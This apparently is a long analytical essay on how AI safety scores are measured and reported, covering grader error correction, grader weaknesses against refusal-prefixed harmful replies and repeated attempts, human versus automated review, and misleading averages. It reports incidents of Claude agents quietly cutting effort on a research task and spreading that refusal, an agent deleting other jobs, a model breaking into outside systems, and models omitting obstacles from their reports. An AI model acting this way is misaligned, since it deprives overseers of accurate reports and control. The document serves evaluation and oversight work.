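Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of cases. More than half of the answers in that validation set were harmful. If the same grader, with the same error rates, marked 10,000 answers of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 230 harmless ones. Agreement would still be 97.7%, but kappa would fall to about 0.45 and only 30% of the flags would be correct. A kappa measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to a set where harm is rare. Recall and the false positive rate are more useful to publish, because readers can combine them with any base rate.

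Readers also need to know how many labelled cases each rate is based on. Six errors in 258 safe answers make a false positive rate of 2.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. An observed rate of zero is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on a classifier that Anthropic built with the help of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In tests on synthetic prompts, it identified 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. With a hypothetical 300 harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

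### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

The formula for correcting a score comes from medical screening, where tests for a disease also make errors. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders. The formula uses specificity, the share of harmless answers that the grader correctly passes, which is one minus the false positive rate.

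The grader's flags consist of harmful answers that it caught and harmless answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader marks 2% of a model's answers as harmful. If it flags 80% of the harmful answers (its recall) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity), the true rate of harmful answers is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. If the specificity is 98% instead, the true rate is zero, because wrongly flagged harmless answers account for the whole 2%.

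A difference of one percentage point in specificity can thus decide whether the corrected score shows any problem at all. To measure specificity to within half a point, people would have to label about 1,500 harmless answers. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the corrected score's margin of error, which includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader flags 2% of 10,000 test answers, and the developer estimated its 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity from 100 harmful and 500 harmless answers that people had labelled. The 95% interval then runs from zero to about 2.3%. The specificity estimate accounts for over 90% of the variance, so labelling more harmful answers or running more test prompts would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first to see which kind of label contributes more to the uncertainty, then spending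 the rest of the budget on that kind.

An automated grader's errors make the raw scores of good and bad models more alike. With 80% recall and 99% specificity, false alarms and missed cases cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%. A model with a lower true rate looks worse than it is because false alarms outnumber missed cases, while one with a higher true rate looks better than it is because more cases are missed than falsely flagged.

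Grader errors distort comparisons between companies most, because each company uses its own grader. In the following invented example, two companies' models each give harmful answers exactly 1% of the time.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 1% |
| Grader's recall | 90% | 60% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers flagged, per 10,000 answers | 90 | 60 |
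| Harmless answers flagged, per 10,000 answers | about 50 | about 10 |
| Reported rate | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Company B's model appears twice as safe as Company A's, mostly because Company B's grader misses four in ten harmful answers. Company A could halve its own reported rate by switching to that grader. Changing graders can also distort comparisons between one company's models, which is a good reason to heed OpenAI's warning that the Astra card's scores can't be compared with older ones because the graders changed.

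Even a large figure is hard to interpret without the grader's error rates. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that an automatic classifier detected sycophancy (undue flattery or agreement) in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The quoted passage doesn't include an error rate. If the classifier caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true figure would be about 5%. If it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1%, the true figure would be nearly 14%. The passage also reports rates of 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Differences that large are harder to explain by grader error, unless the grader is much less accurate on those subjects.

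### When the correction fails

The formula can produce impossible results, such as negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a grader that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result. Their grader had made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. A grader can therefore give a nearly correct overall rate while misjudging many individual cases, and that rate doesn't help anyone who has to act on one of those cases.

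Low recall makes the reported failure rate too low, unless false alarms make up the difference. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader used on AI agents that handle transactions with customers, and found that it caught about 20% of the known patterns of failure. If such a grader never raised false alarms, its reported rate would have to be multiplied by about five to get the true rate. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because it measured recall on patterns of failure and not on individual turns of a conversation. It concludes more firmly that a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because the grader may be missing whatever is going wrong.

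*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the correction's general weakness to the formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.1 percentage points becomes 0.13 points when J is 0.79 and a full point when J is 0.1.

That paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which takes the harmful share that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's flag rates on the full test and on the sample. This can give a narrower margin of error. But Lee and colleagues show that existing alternatives to the 1978 formula can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the test, for example because it contains more harmful answers. The 1978 formula can handle a different mix of harmful and harmless answers.

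Correcting a score for an automated grader's errors works only if the grader's recall and specificity are the same on the full data as on the labelled sample, which is a large assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It estimated the model's recall from 70 labelled pairs and its specificity from 94, then applied both estimates to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The assumption is less likely to hold for safety tests, because a grader's error rates can depend on how the answers are written.

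### Answers that sound safe

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight graders on 600 replies to harmful requests, half of them harmful and half refusals. The graders judged each reply with and without a fixed piece of text added before or after it. The reply itself stayed the same, so any verdict that changed from right to wrong was the grader's error. To separate these errors from ordinary randomness, the researchers also had most of the graders judge identical replies three times.

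GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged 291 of 300 harmful replies. When a perfunctory refusal was added before the same harmful text, it changed 58 of those verdicts (19.9%) to safe, so the share of harmful replies it caught fell from 97% to 78%. Adding the refusal changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4, a classifier built to filter harmful content, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when an introduction presented the material as part of a university course. The verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another purpose-built classifier, never changed more than they did through random variation alone.

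GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7% under a stricter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and judge only usable harmful content. The original rubric already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail, so a sensible-looking rubric is weak evidence that a grader is sound, and developers have to test the grader itself.

Adding a refusal arguably changes what a reply asserts as well as its style, and additions that changed only the tone had much less effect, altering about 2% of correct verdicts on the two weakest graders. The additions were also artificial, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. But real models differ in how they introduce a harmful answer. If two models answered harmfully 10% of the time, and only one habitually began those answers with a refusal, a grader with GPT-4o-mini's weakness would score that model at about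 7.8% and the other at about 9.7%, ignoring false alarms. Further training could also teach a model to add such openings, which would improve its measured safety without changing the harmful content it provides.

Automated graders can make errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite answers as bullet points, as news or as a story. The changes hardly affected human judgements. The story style made some graders more likely to rate harmful answers as safe, while bullet points slightly improved every grader's accuracy.

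Rewriting the rubric has limits too. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that graders generally don't follow a definition of safety supplied in the prompt, and rely on their own boundary between safe and unsafe instead. Zhou and colleagues did get an improvement from a new prompt, but their stricter rubric changed which features of a reply the grader should ignore, and may not have asked it to apply an unfamiliar definition of harm. The risk is greater for a developer whose policy differs from the grader's boundary, because it could publish a detailed policy and then report a score that measures compliance with the grader's boundary instead.

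### Answers selected to fool a grader

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that automated graders perform only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests, in which testers use special prompts or repeated attempts to make a model break its rules. The study used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and several attack methods, and compared the verdicts of four safety graders with human labels for 6,642 of the resulting answers. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, many of the graders' accuracies were close to 50%. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't solve the problem. Averaging several graders didn't either, because they often made the same mistakes.

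This result is less general than it sounds because of how the researchers chose the answers. They first ran every answer through another automated grader, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the ones it flagged as harmful. People judged 1,437 of these to be harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. This selection excluded the plain refusals that any grader would have got right, leaving only truly harmful answers and harmless ones that StrongREJECT had misjudged. A grader with near-chance accuracy on this set could therefore be much more accurate on a whole test. The study also provides little evidence about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled them.

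Its finding about repeated attempts is more solid. An attack called Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if a grader flags any of the answers. In this study it could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so a model that never gave in would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. With 10,000 attempts, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes a false alarm practically certain. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision, and the lowest afterwards. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed cases, so it is only half of the correction in the 1978 formula. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each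 request before counting the attack as a success.

### Models that grade their own kind

A model may favour answers from its own company's models when it grades them. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's test for this bias. Anthropic had Claude models rate transcripts and measured whether the ratings rose when it told the grader that Claude had written the transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The effect for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

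That is reassuring about the effect of the label, but it leaves open whether a grader favours answers that resemble its own when nobody has told it who wrote them, which is the usual situation in a safety test. A small average bias can also matter if a score depends on a threshold and many answers fall close to it. A developer could check for both problems by having people label answers from its own and other companies' models, then comparing the grader's recall and false positive rate on each group.

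### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

In Anthropic's self-assessment system, which the company described in October 2026, Claude acts as an automated grader of its own conversations in real traffic. Business Today reports that the system has been running since June, covers a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5. The published figures are 78% agreement with a heavier classifier's flags, 94% agreement on the high-priority flags, and a 1% false positive rate.

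The two agreement percentages imply lower agreement on the less urgent cases. If a fifth of the classifier's flags were high-priority, self-assessment would find about 74% of the rest, compared with 62% if half were.

The 1% is harder to interpret, because Business Today does not explain what it is a percentage of. A false positive rate is normally the share of harmless conversations that the system wrongly flags, but people also use the term loosely for the share of flags that are wrong. The two readings give very different results when harm is rare. The table is based on a million conversations with an invented base rate of 0.1%, and it treats the 78% as true recall.

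| | 1% of harmless conversations | 1% of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 780 | 780 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | about 8 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | about 7% | 99% |

In the first case, reviewers would have to read almost 14 flagged conversations to find a harmful one, compared with 1,000 without the system. In the second, nearly every flag would be right. The standard definition is probably the intended one, and a precision of 7% would be tolerable for notes that only mark conversations for later review, but a poor basis for closing accounts. A person could tell the two cases apart by reading twenty randomly chosen flagged conversations.

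Because the reference labels come from a program, the 78% also depends on that program's false alarms. Suppose the heavier classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the same million conversations, it would flag 900 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Self-assessment would match 78% of these 1,899 flags, or about 1,481. Those matches could include all 900 harmful conversations or as few as 482, depending on how many of the classifier's false alarms self-assessment repeats. A more accurate reviewer could score lower than a less accurate one because it repeats fewer of those false alarms.

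When Claude assesses a conversation it has just taken part in, a user who disguised a harmful request well enough to get an answer may also have disguised it well enough to avoid a flag, because the same model is judging the same text. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards. An average over all flagged conversations would hide these misses if most misuse is poorly disguised.

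Even human labels need a clear definition of what counts as a correct flag. When Claude Sonnet 5 searched the unfiltered contractor conversations, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flags may have correctly identified dangerous content, but the search found no malicious users in those 62 transcripts. The conversations may have included none, or Sonnet 5 may have missed them.

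Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic itself recommended that developers validate AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty. Business Today reports the self-assessment figures as comparisons between programs, without a margin of error. Validating the conversations that the system passed would be the hard part, because someone who read 10,000 of them at random would find only about two harmful ones at a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 78%. Anthropic would do better to have people read a sample weighted towards conversations that other detectors found suspicious.

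## What human review adds, and whether reports should name the reviewer

When developers correct a score for an automated grader's errors, they treat human labels as the truth. But people disagree with one another, get tired, and tend to accept a program's answer if they have already seen it. Whether a person reviews better than a program depends on the task and on what the person can see.

### How often people agree with each other

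Contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, compared alternative answers and chose the better ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that these contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its contractors agreed only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. People probably agree more often on safety labels, at least in the easy cases, because spotting a blatantly harmful answer is easier than choosing the better of two decent ones.

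This disagreement limits how well any grader can appear to do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and a group of people, mostly graduate students, compare the same pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, two people agreed on 81% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85%.

It seems odd that a program could agree with people more than they agree with each other, but it can happen if the program is more consistent. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each person picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

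p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81

and p is about 0.89. A perfect grader would therefore match one person's labels only 89% of the time. A grader that matched 85% of them would be right on about 94% of pairs, more often than the people who were checking it. The independence assumption is generous, though. If people and GPT-4 share a weakness, such as a liking for long answers, they will agree on wrong answers too, and the calculation will overstate how often both are right.

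Developers can raise this limit by using more readers. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three people would be right about 97% of the time.

Models do much worse when the judgement requires research experience. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

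To judge whether a safety experiment is worth running, a developer should still ask a person, and preferably several, because an expert who matches 77% of the labels still gets nearly a quarter wrong. The case for preferring a human reviewer is much weaker when the task is to check ordinary answers against a written policy.

### Rare cases, fatigue and deference

People often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that much of it comes from the habit of pressing "no". Reading transcripts is slower and more deliberate than searching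 images, so these rates don't apply to it, but a reviewer who has dismissed two hundred false alarms in a row is in a similar position.

Automated filtering therefore probably makes human readers better at recognising the harmful cases that remain, as well as saving them time. In the invented pipeline of a million transcripts, the second program raised the harmful share of what people read from about 1% to 42%. For the same reason, a developer that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the cases are harmful will probably overstate how well they do on an ordinary day.

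Monotonous work tires people quickly. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

Time per case also limits how much a reviewer can read. Adults read English prose silently at around 240 words a minute, or about 2,400 words in ten minutes. The transcript of an AI agent's long task can be many times that length, and one of 100,000 words would take about seven hours to read. Unless the developer says otherwise, a person who reviewed such a transcript almost certainly read only extracts or a summary.

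The most serious weakness of human review may be that reviewers defer to the machine's verdict, which undermines the check they are there to provide. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

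Zheng and colleagues saw something similar. When a person had disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. This result is harder to interpret, because some people may have deferred to a machine and others may have noticed their own mistakes.

In an escalation queue, hiding the program's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own is only partly effective, because reviewers already know that a program flagged every case they see. Mixing in some cases that no program flagged would remove this hint, but reviewers would have more to read.

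### The agents that stopped looking for new techniques

An incident in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of what human review adds. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scorer. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work mainly through scores, datasets and summaries.

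One agent noted in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It recorded that decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The automated scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

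The incident is better evidence for reading the original material than for having a human do the reading. The person knew how fast to expect the work to go and had access to the notebook, but didn't judge any single output better than the scorer did. The agents had written their decision in the notebook, so a language model that read it every hour would have had a good chance of finding the decision on the first day. The researchers could have opened the notebook that day too.

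It also bears on an argument elsewhere in Anthropic's report that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging" (a model quietly putting in less effort across many tasks) is likely to be mitigated. As summarised in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the argument is that moderate slowdowns do no critical harm, severe ones would be obvious at the project level, and researchers remain engaged and sceptical. Somebody noticed a slowdown in the notebook case, as the argument predicts, but it took three days and depended on someone having a fair idea of normal progress, which will be harder to maintain as agents do more of the research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the argument overconfident, particularly about low effort caused by a lack of motivation rather than a deliberate plan.

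thezvi also disputes what went wrong. Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned, and reluctance to supply them isn't obviously a fault. On this view the failure lay mostly in the process: a model that is going to refuse should be free to refuse openly. That would also have made the reviewer's job simple, because an open refusal can go straight to a person.

Other incidents in the report also seem to favour human review. An agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of other jobs, and was discovered because of the damage. Filters that should have kept a set of transcripts about deceptive behaviour out of Claude's training data were misconfigured for several model generations, and staff found out only while investigating odd behaviour in a new model. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that the detection systems were almost never the first to find a problem. But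 these incidents come from a chapter on failures of safety processes, which would have had little reason to include a problem that a monitor caught promptly. People also overlooked the misconfigured filters for as long as the detection systems did.

### Reasons to name the reviewer

People and programs make different mistakes, so knowing which produced a figure helps readers judge how it might be wrong. Some of the automated graders that Zhou and colleagues tested misjudged harmful answers that began with a perfunctory refusal. A person who read the whole answer would probably not make that mistake, but people are more prone to boredom and to missing rare cases. If a developer replaces human reviewers with a language model and its reported rate of harm falls, readers need to know about the change before they credit the model under review with the improvement.

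A second reviewer also adds much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful cases. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, both will miss about 40 if their errors are unrelated, but 200 if they miss the same ones, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Models from the same family share training data and methods, so they are more likely to miss mostly the same cases than a model and a person are.

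According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of its own report before publication. The model could search much of the company's internal Slack, confidential documents and source code, and it finished in 24 minutes. It wrote that the section was honest and broadly faithful to Anthropic's internal views. It also wrote that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because the mechanism it described for excluding data from training had repeatedly failed.

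That is a useful criticism, and few human reviewers could search so much material in 24 minutes. But Mythos 5 was also one of the main models the section assessed for risk. If it were misaligned in a way Anthropic hadn't discovered, its approval would be worth very little. Readers can take this into account only because Anthropic disclosed who the reviewer was.

Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. A hundred contractors who follow the same faulty instructions will make the same error a hundred times.

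Accountability is another reason for human review. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside systems, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a follow-up letter asking which models, evaluation types and period the 141,006 "reviewed" runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that it had found every incident. The last question was the right one to ask, because the agentic search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Investigators can ask a person who reviewed a case to explain the verdict, and may find that the reviewer lacked the necessary expertise. The company is responsible for the published figure whether or not a person reviewed the cases, so accountability depends more on having someone who will answer for the review than on having a person read every case.

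### Project Lily and users' privacy

Users have their own reason to care whether a reviewer is a person. Cox (September 2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and improve the model's replies. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

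International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the contractors summarise what a user was trying to do and rate several versions of ChatGPT's reply from one to seven. They don't see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter first removes names, addresses and similar details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying information, particularly in short conversations. Reviewers also receive a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include a location. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

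OpenAI had discussed human review on its website mainly in connection with safety concerns and breaches of its terms. The company did not directly answer when asked whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that permits this is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. Anthropic also has people read real conversations to improve its models. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic does this only for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first.

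Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's manual safety reviews, and that its contractors flag factual errors only when they are obvious. A developer that published a single total for "conversations reviewed by people" could include both kinds of review, and the total would look like a large investment in safety when most of it was work on tone and emojis.

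The project also gives some idea of the conditions in which people assign labels. One reviewer told reporters that the work was "very rote" and that the guidelines often changed and contradicted themselves. Reviewers earned over $50 an hour, so the project was not using the cheapest labour available. If guidelines for safety labels change in the same way, the reported rate of harmful answers could change from one quarter to the next even if the model stays the same.

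When people read more conversations to improve a safety figure, more users' private conversations are exposed to strangers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing, a more private form of safety checking, to eligible business and API customers but not to consumer ChatGPT users. Even under this system, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. Users can weigh more oversight against less privacy only if the developer tells them when the reviewer is a person.

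### Objections to naming the reviewer

The words "human reviewed" could cover a three-second glance at a program's summary, and readers would probably trust the figure more than it deserved. This is a good objection to using those two words alone, but a weaker one if the label also gives the time spent and the material read. Those two details would make Anthropic's roughly 50 human-read cases a week easier to interpret.

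Much review is also done by people and automated tools together, so neither "human" nor "automated" describes it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch models that the company had trained to sabotage it but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two benign models. Measuring how much each contributed would require testing the person and the agent separately. The test was also very small. A method that caught only 40% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 6% of the time.

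Developers can still describe work that people and programs share. When Anthropic searched its unfiltered contractor conversations, a Claude model screened all of them and staff read 62 of the ones it flagged. Clubic adds that staff also read a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and that they found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Describing this division of work takes a few sentences and leaves little doubt about who did what. When a person and a program work on the same case, the developer can say so and say who made the final decision.

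A more serious worry is that details of the review will help people or models avoid detection. Someone planning misuse would benefit from knowing that alerts reach staff only in office hours, or that a monitor samples one conversation in 500. Models can learn such details too, because published text ends up in training data. The transcripts that got through Anthropic's broken filters came from a public research repository. thezvi quotes the company's finding that several later models could continue fragments of these transcripts in a way that suggested familiarity.

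Much of this danger comes from details that readers don't need. Knowing the monitor's threshold, prompt or hours of operation helps an attacker a great deal, while knowing that a trained employee read the full transcript helps very little. Developers could publish information about the human review and give the monitor's details to auditors, or publish those details once they have closed any gap they expose.

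The objection that accuracy matters more than the reviewer's identity is mostly right. A program with 95% recall and a low false positive rate is better than a person with 60% recall, and a reader who had trustworthy error rates for both would gain little from knowing which was the person. But a developer can calculate an error rate only by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with reference labels, which come from another reviewer. The labels behind Anthropic's self-assessment figure of 78%, for example, came from another program, so the figure's reliability depends on that program's accuracy. A report that publishes an error rate therefore still needs to say who or what supplied the reference labels.

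### What a useful label would contain

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a good example of how to report an outside review when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) signed their work, stated that they had relied solely on the internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

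Claude Mythos 5 had far wider access to internal evidence than the three people did, but they were far more independent of the model under assessment. A label of only "human" or "AI" would have omitted both facts, and a reader who saw only the phrase "independent human review" might have assumed that METR investigated inside the company.

A developer could describe routine review the same way, and EU platform rules already require similar descriptions for content moderation. The entries in this table are invented.

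| | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | "Human reviewed" | A security employee, after a language model from the same family as the agent |
| What they saw | "Flagged cases" | The full transcript and network logs, with the model's verdict hidden at first |
| How long they took | "Carefully assessed" | A median of 40 minutes for a median of 8,000 words |
| What they could do | "Escalated as appropriate" | Pause the workload without asking a manager |

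The third row lets readers check whether the reviewer had time to read the transcript. At 240 words a minute, 8,000 words take about 33 minutes, so 40 minutes is enough to read the whole transcript once but leaves little time to investigate it. The last row shows whether the review could stop harm or only record it.

The label would be much more useful if the developer also reported the reviewers' error rate. To measure how often two reviewers agree, the developer could pay a second person $50 an hour to reread 1,000 cases, which would cost about $8,300 at ten minutes per case. Specialists would cost several times more, but that is still a small sum for a company that employs tens of thousands of agents. Agreement rates don't show the mistakes that both reviewers make, so the developer would also need to mix in some cases whose correct verdict it already knows.

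## How averages and unclear denominators hide failures

A correctly calculated percentage can mislead readers even if the developer's reviewers made no mistakes, because the developer chooses what to average, how many cases to test and what total to divide by.

### Averages over categories

Suppose a safety test covers ten categories of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. A model answers safely 99.5% of the time in nine categories and 80% of the time in the tenth. The average of the ten scores is 97.6%. If the developer instead pools all the prompts, and only 1% of them belong to the tenth category, the score is 99.3%. A reader who sees only one of these overall scores can't tell that the model fails one time in five in the tenth category.

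Pooling also makes it hard to notice when one category gets worse. Suppose the previous model scored 99.5% in all ten categories. The fall to 80% in the smallest category lowers the pooled score by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of a test with 2,000 prompts. Someone who looked at that category alone would see about four failures in 20 prompts, where the previous model probably had none.

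If the prompts resemble real traffic, the pooled score estimates how often users get a harmful answer. But someone planning an attack chooses what to ask about, so the score in the weakest category is a better guide to what harmful answers they could get.

OpenAI looks at its own results this way. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although the model had improved in some respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models in the next release performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A single alignment score could easily have stayed the same despite this increase in omissions.

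Figures on safety filters have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable models hand a request over to a less capable model when a filter detects a risky subject. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity but only 40% in biology, so the overall figure overstates the drop for biologists. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, then out of every 100 old blocks, about 75 were in cybersecurity and fell to 30, while 25 were in biology and fell to 15. Biology's share of all blocks would then have risen from a quarter to a third. The count of blocks also doesn't separate false alarms from correctly stopped attacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as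 the old ones, but showing that would take a separate measurement.

### Sessions and queries

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said that the filters activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi described the same filters as firing about 5% of the time on a user's "natural set of queries". The difference between counting sessions and counting queries is large, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries, each with the same independent chance of setting off a filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries.

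The average also combines users with very different experiences. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?", although the same question soon received a normal answer. Suppose that 4% of sessions concerned biology and the filters interrupted 90% of those and 1% of all others. The overall rate would be under 5%, even though Fable would be almost useless to biologists.

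### Repeated attempts

Most safety scores give the chance that a model fails on a single attempt, but users and attackers can try repeatedly. If a model fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% failure rate therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts.

OpenAI's results on prompt injection show how much this matters for scores close to 100%. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports that robustness against these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged per query. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test, in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. The table converts these scores into the chance of at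 least one failure over repeated attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Score per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 99.79% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

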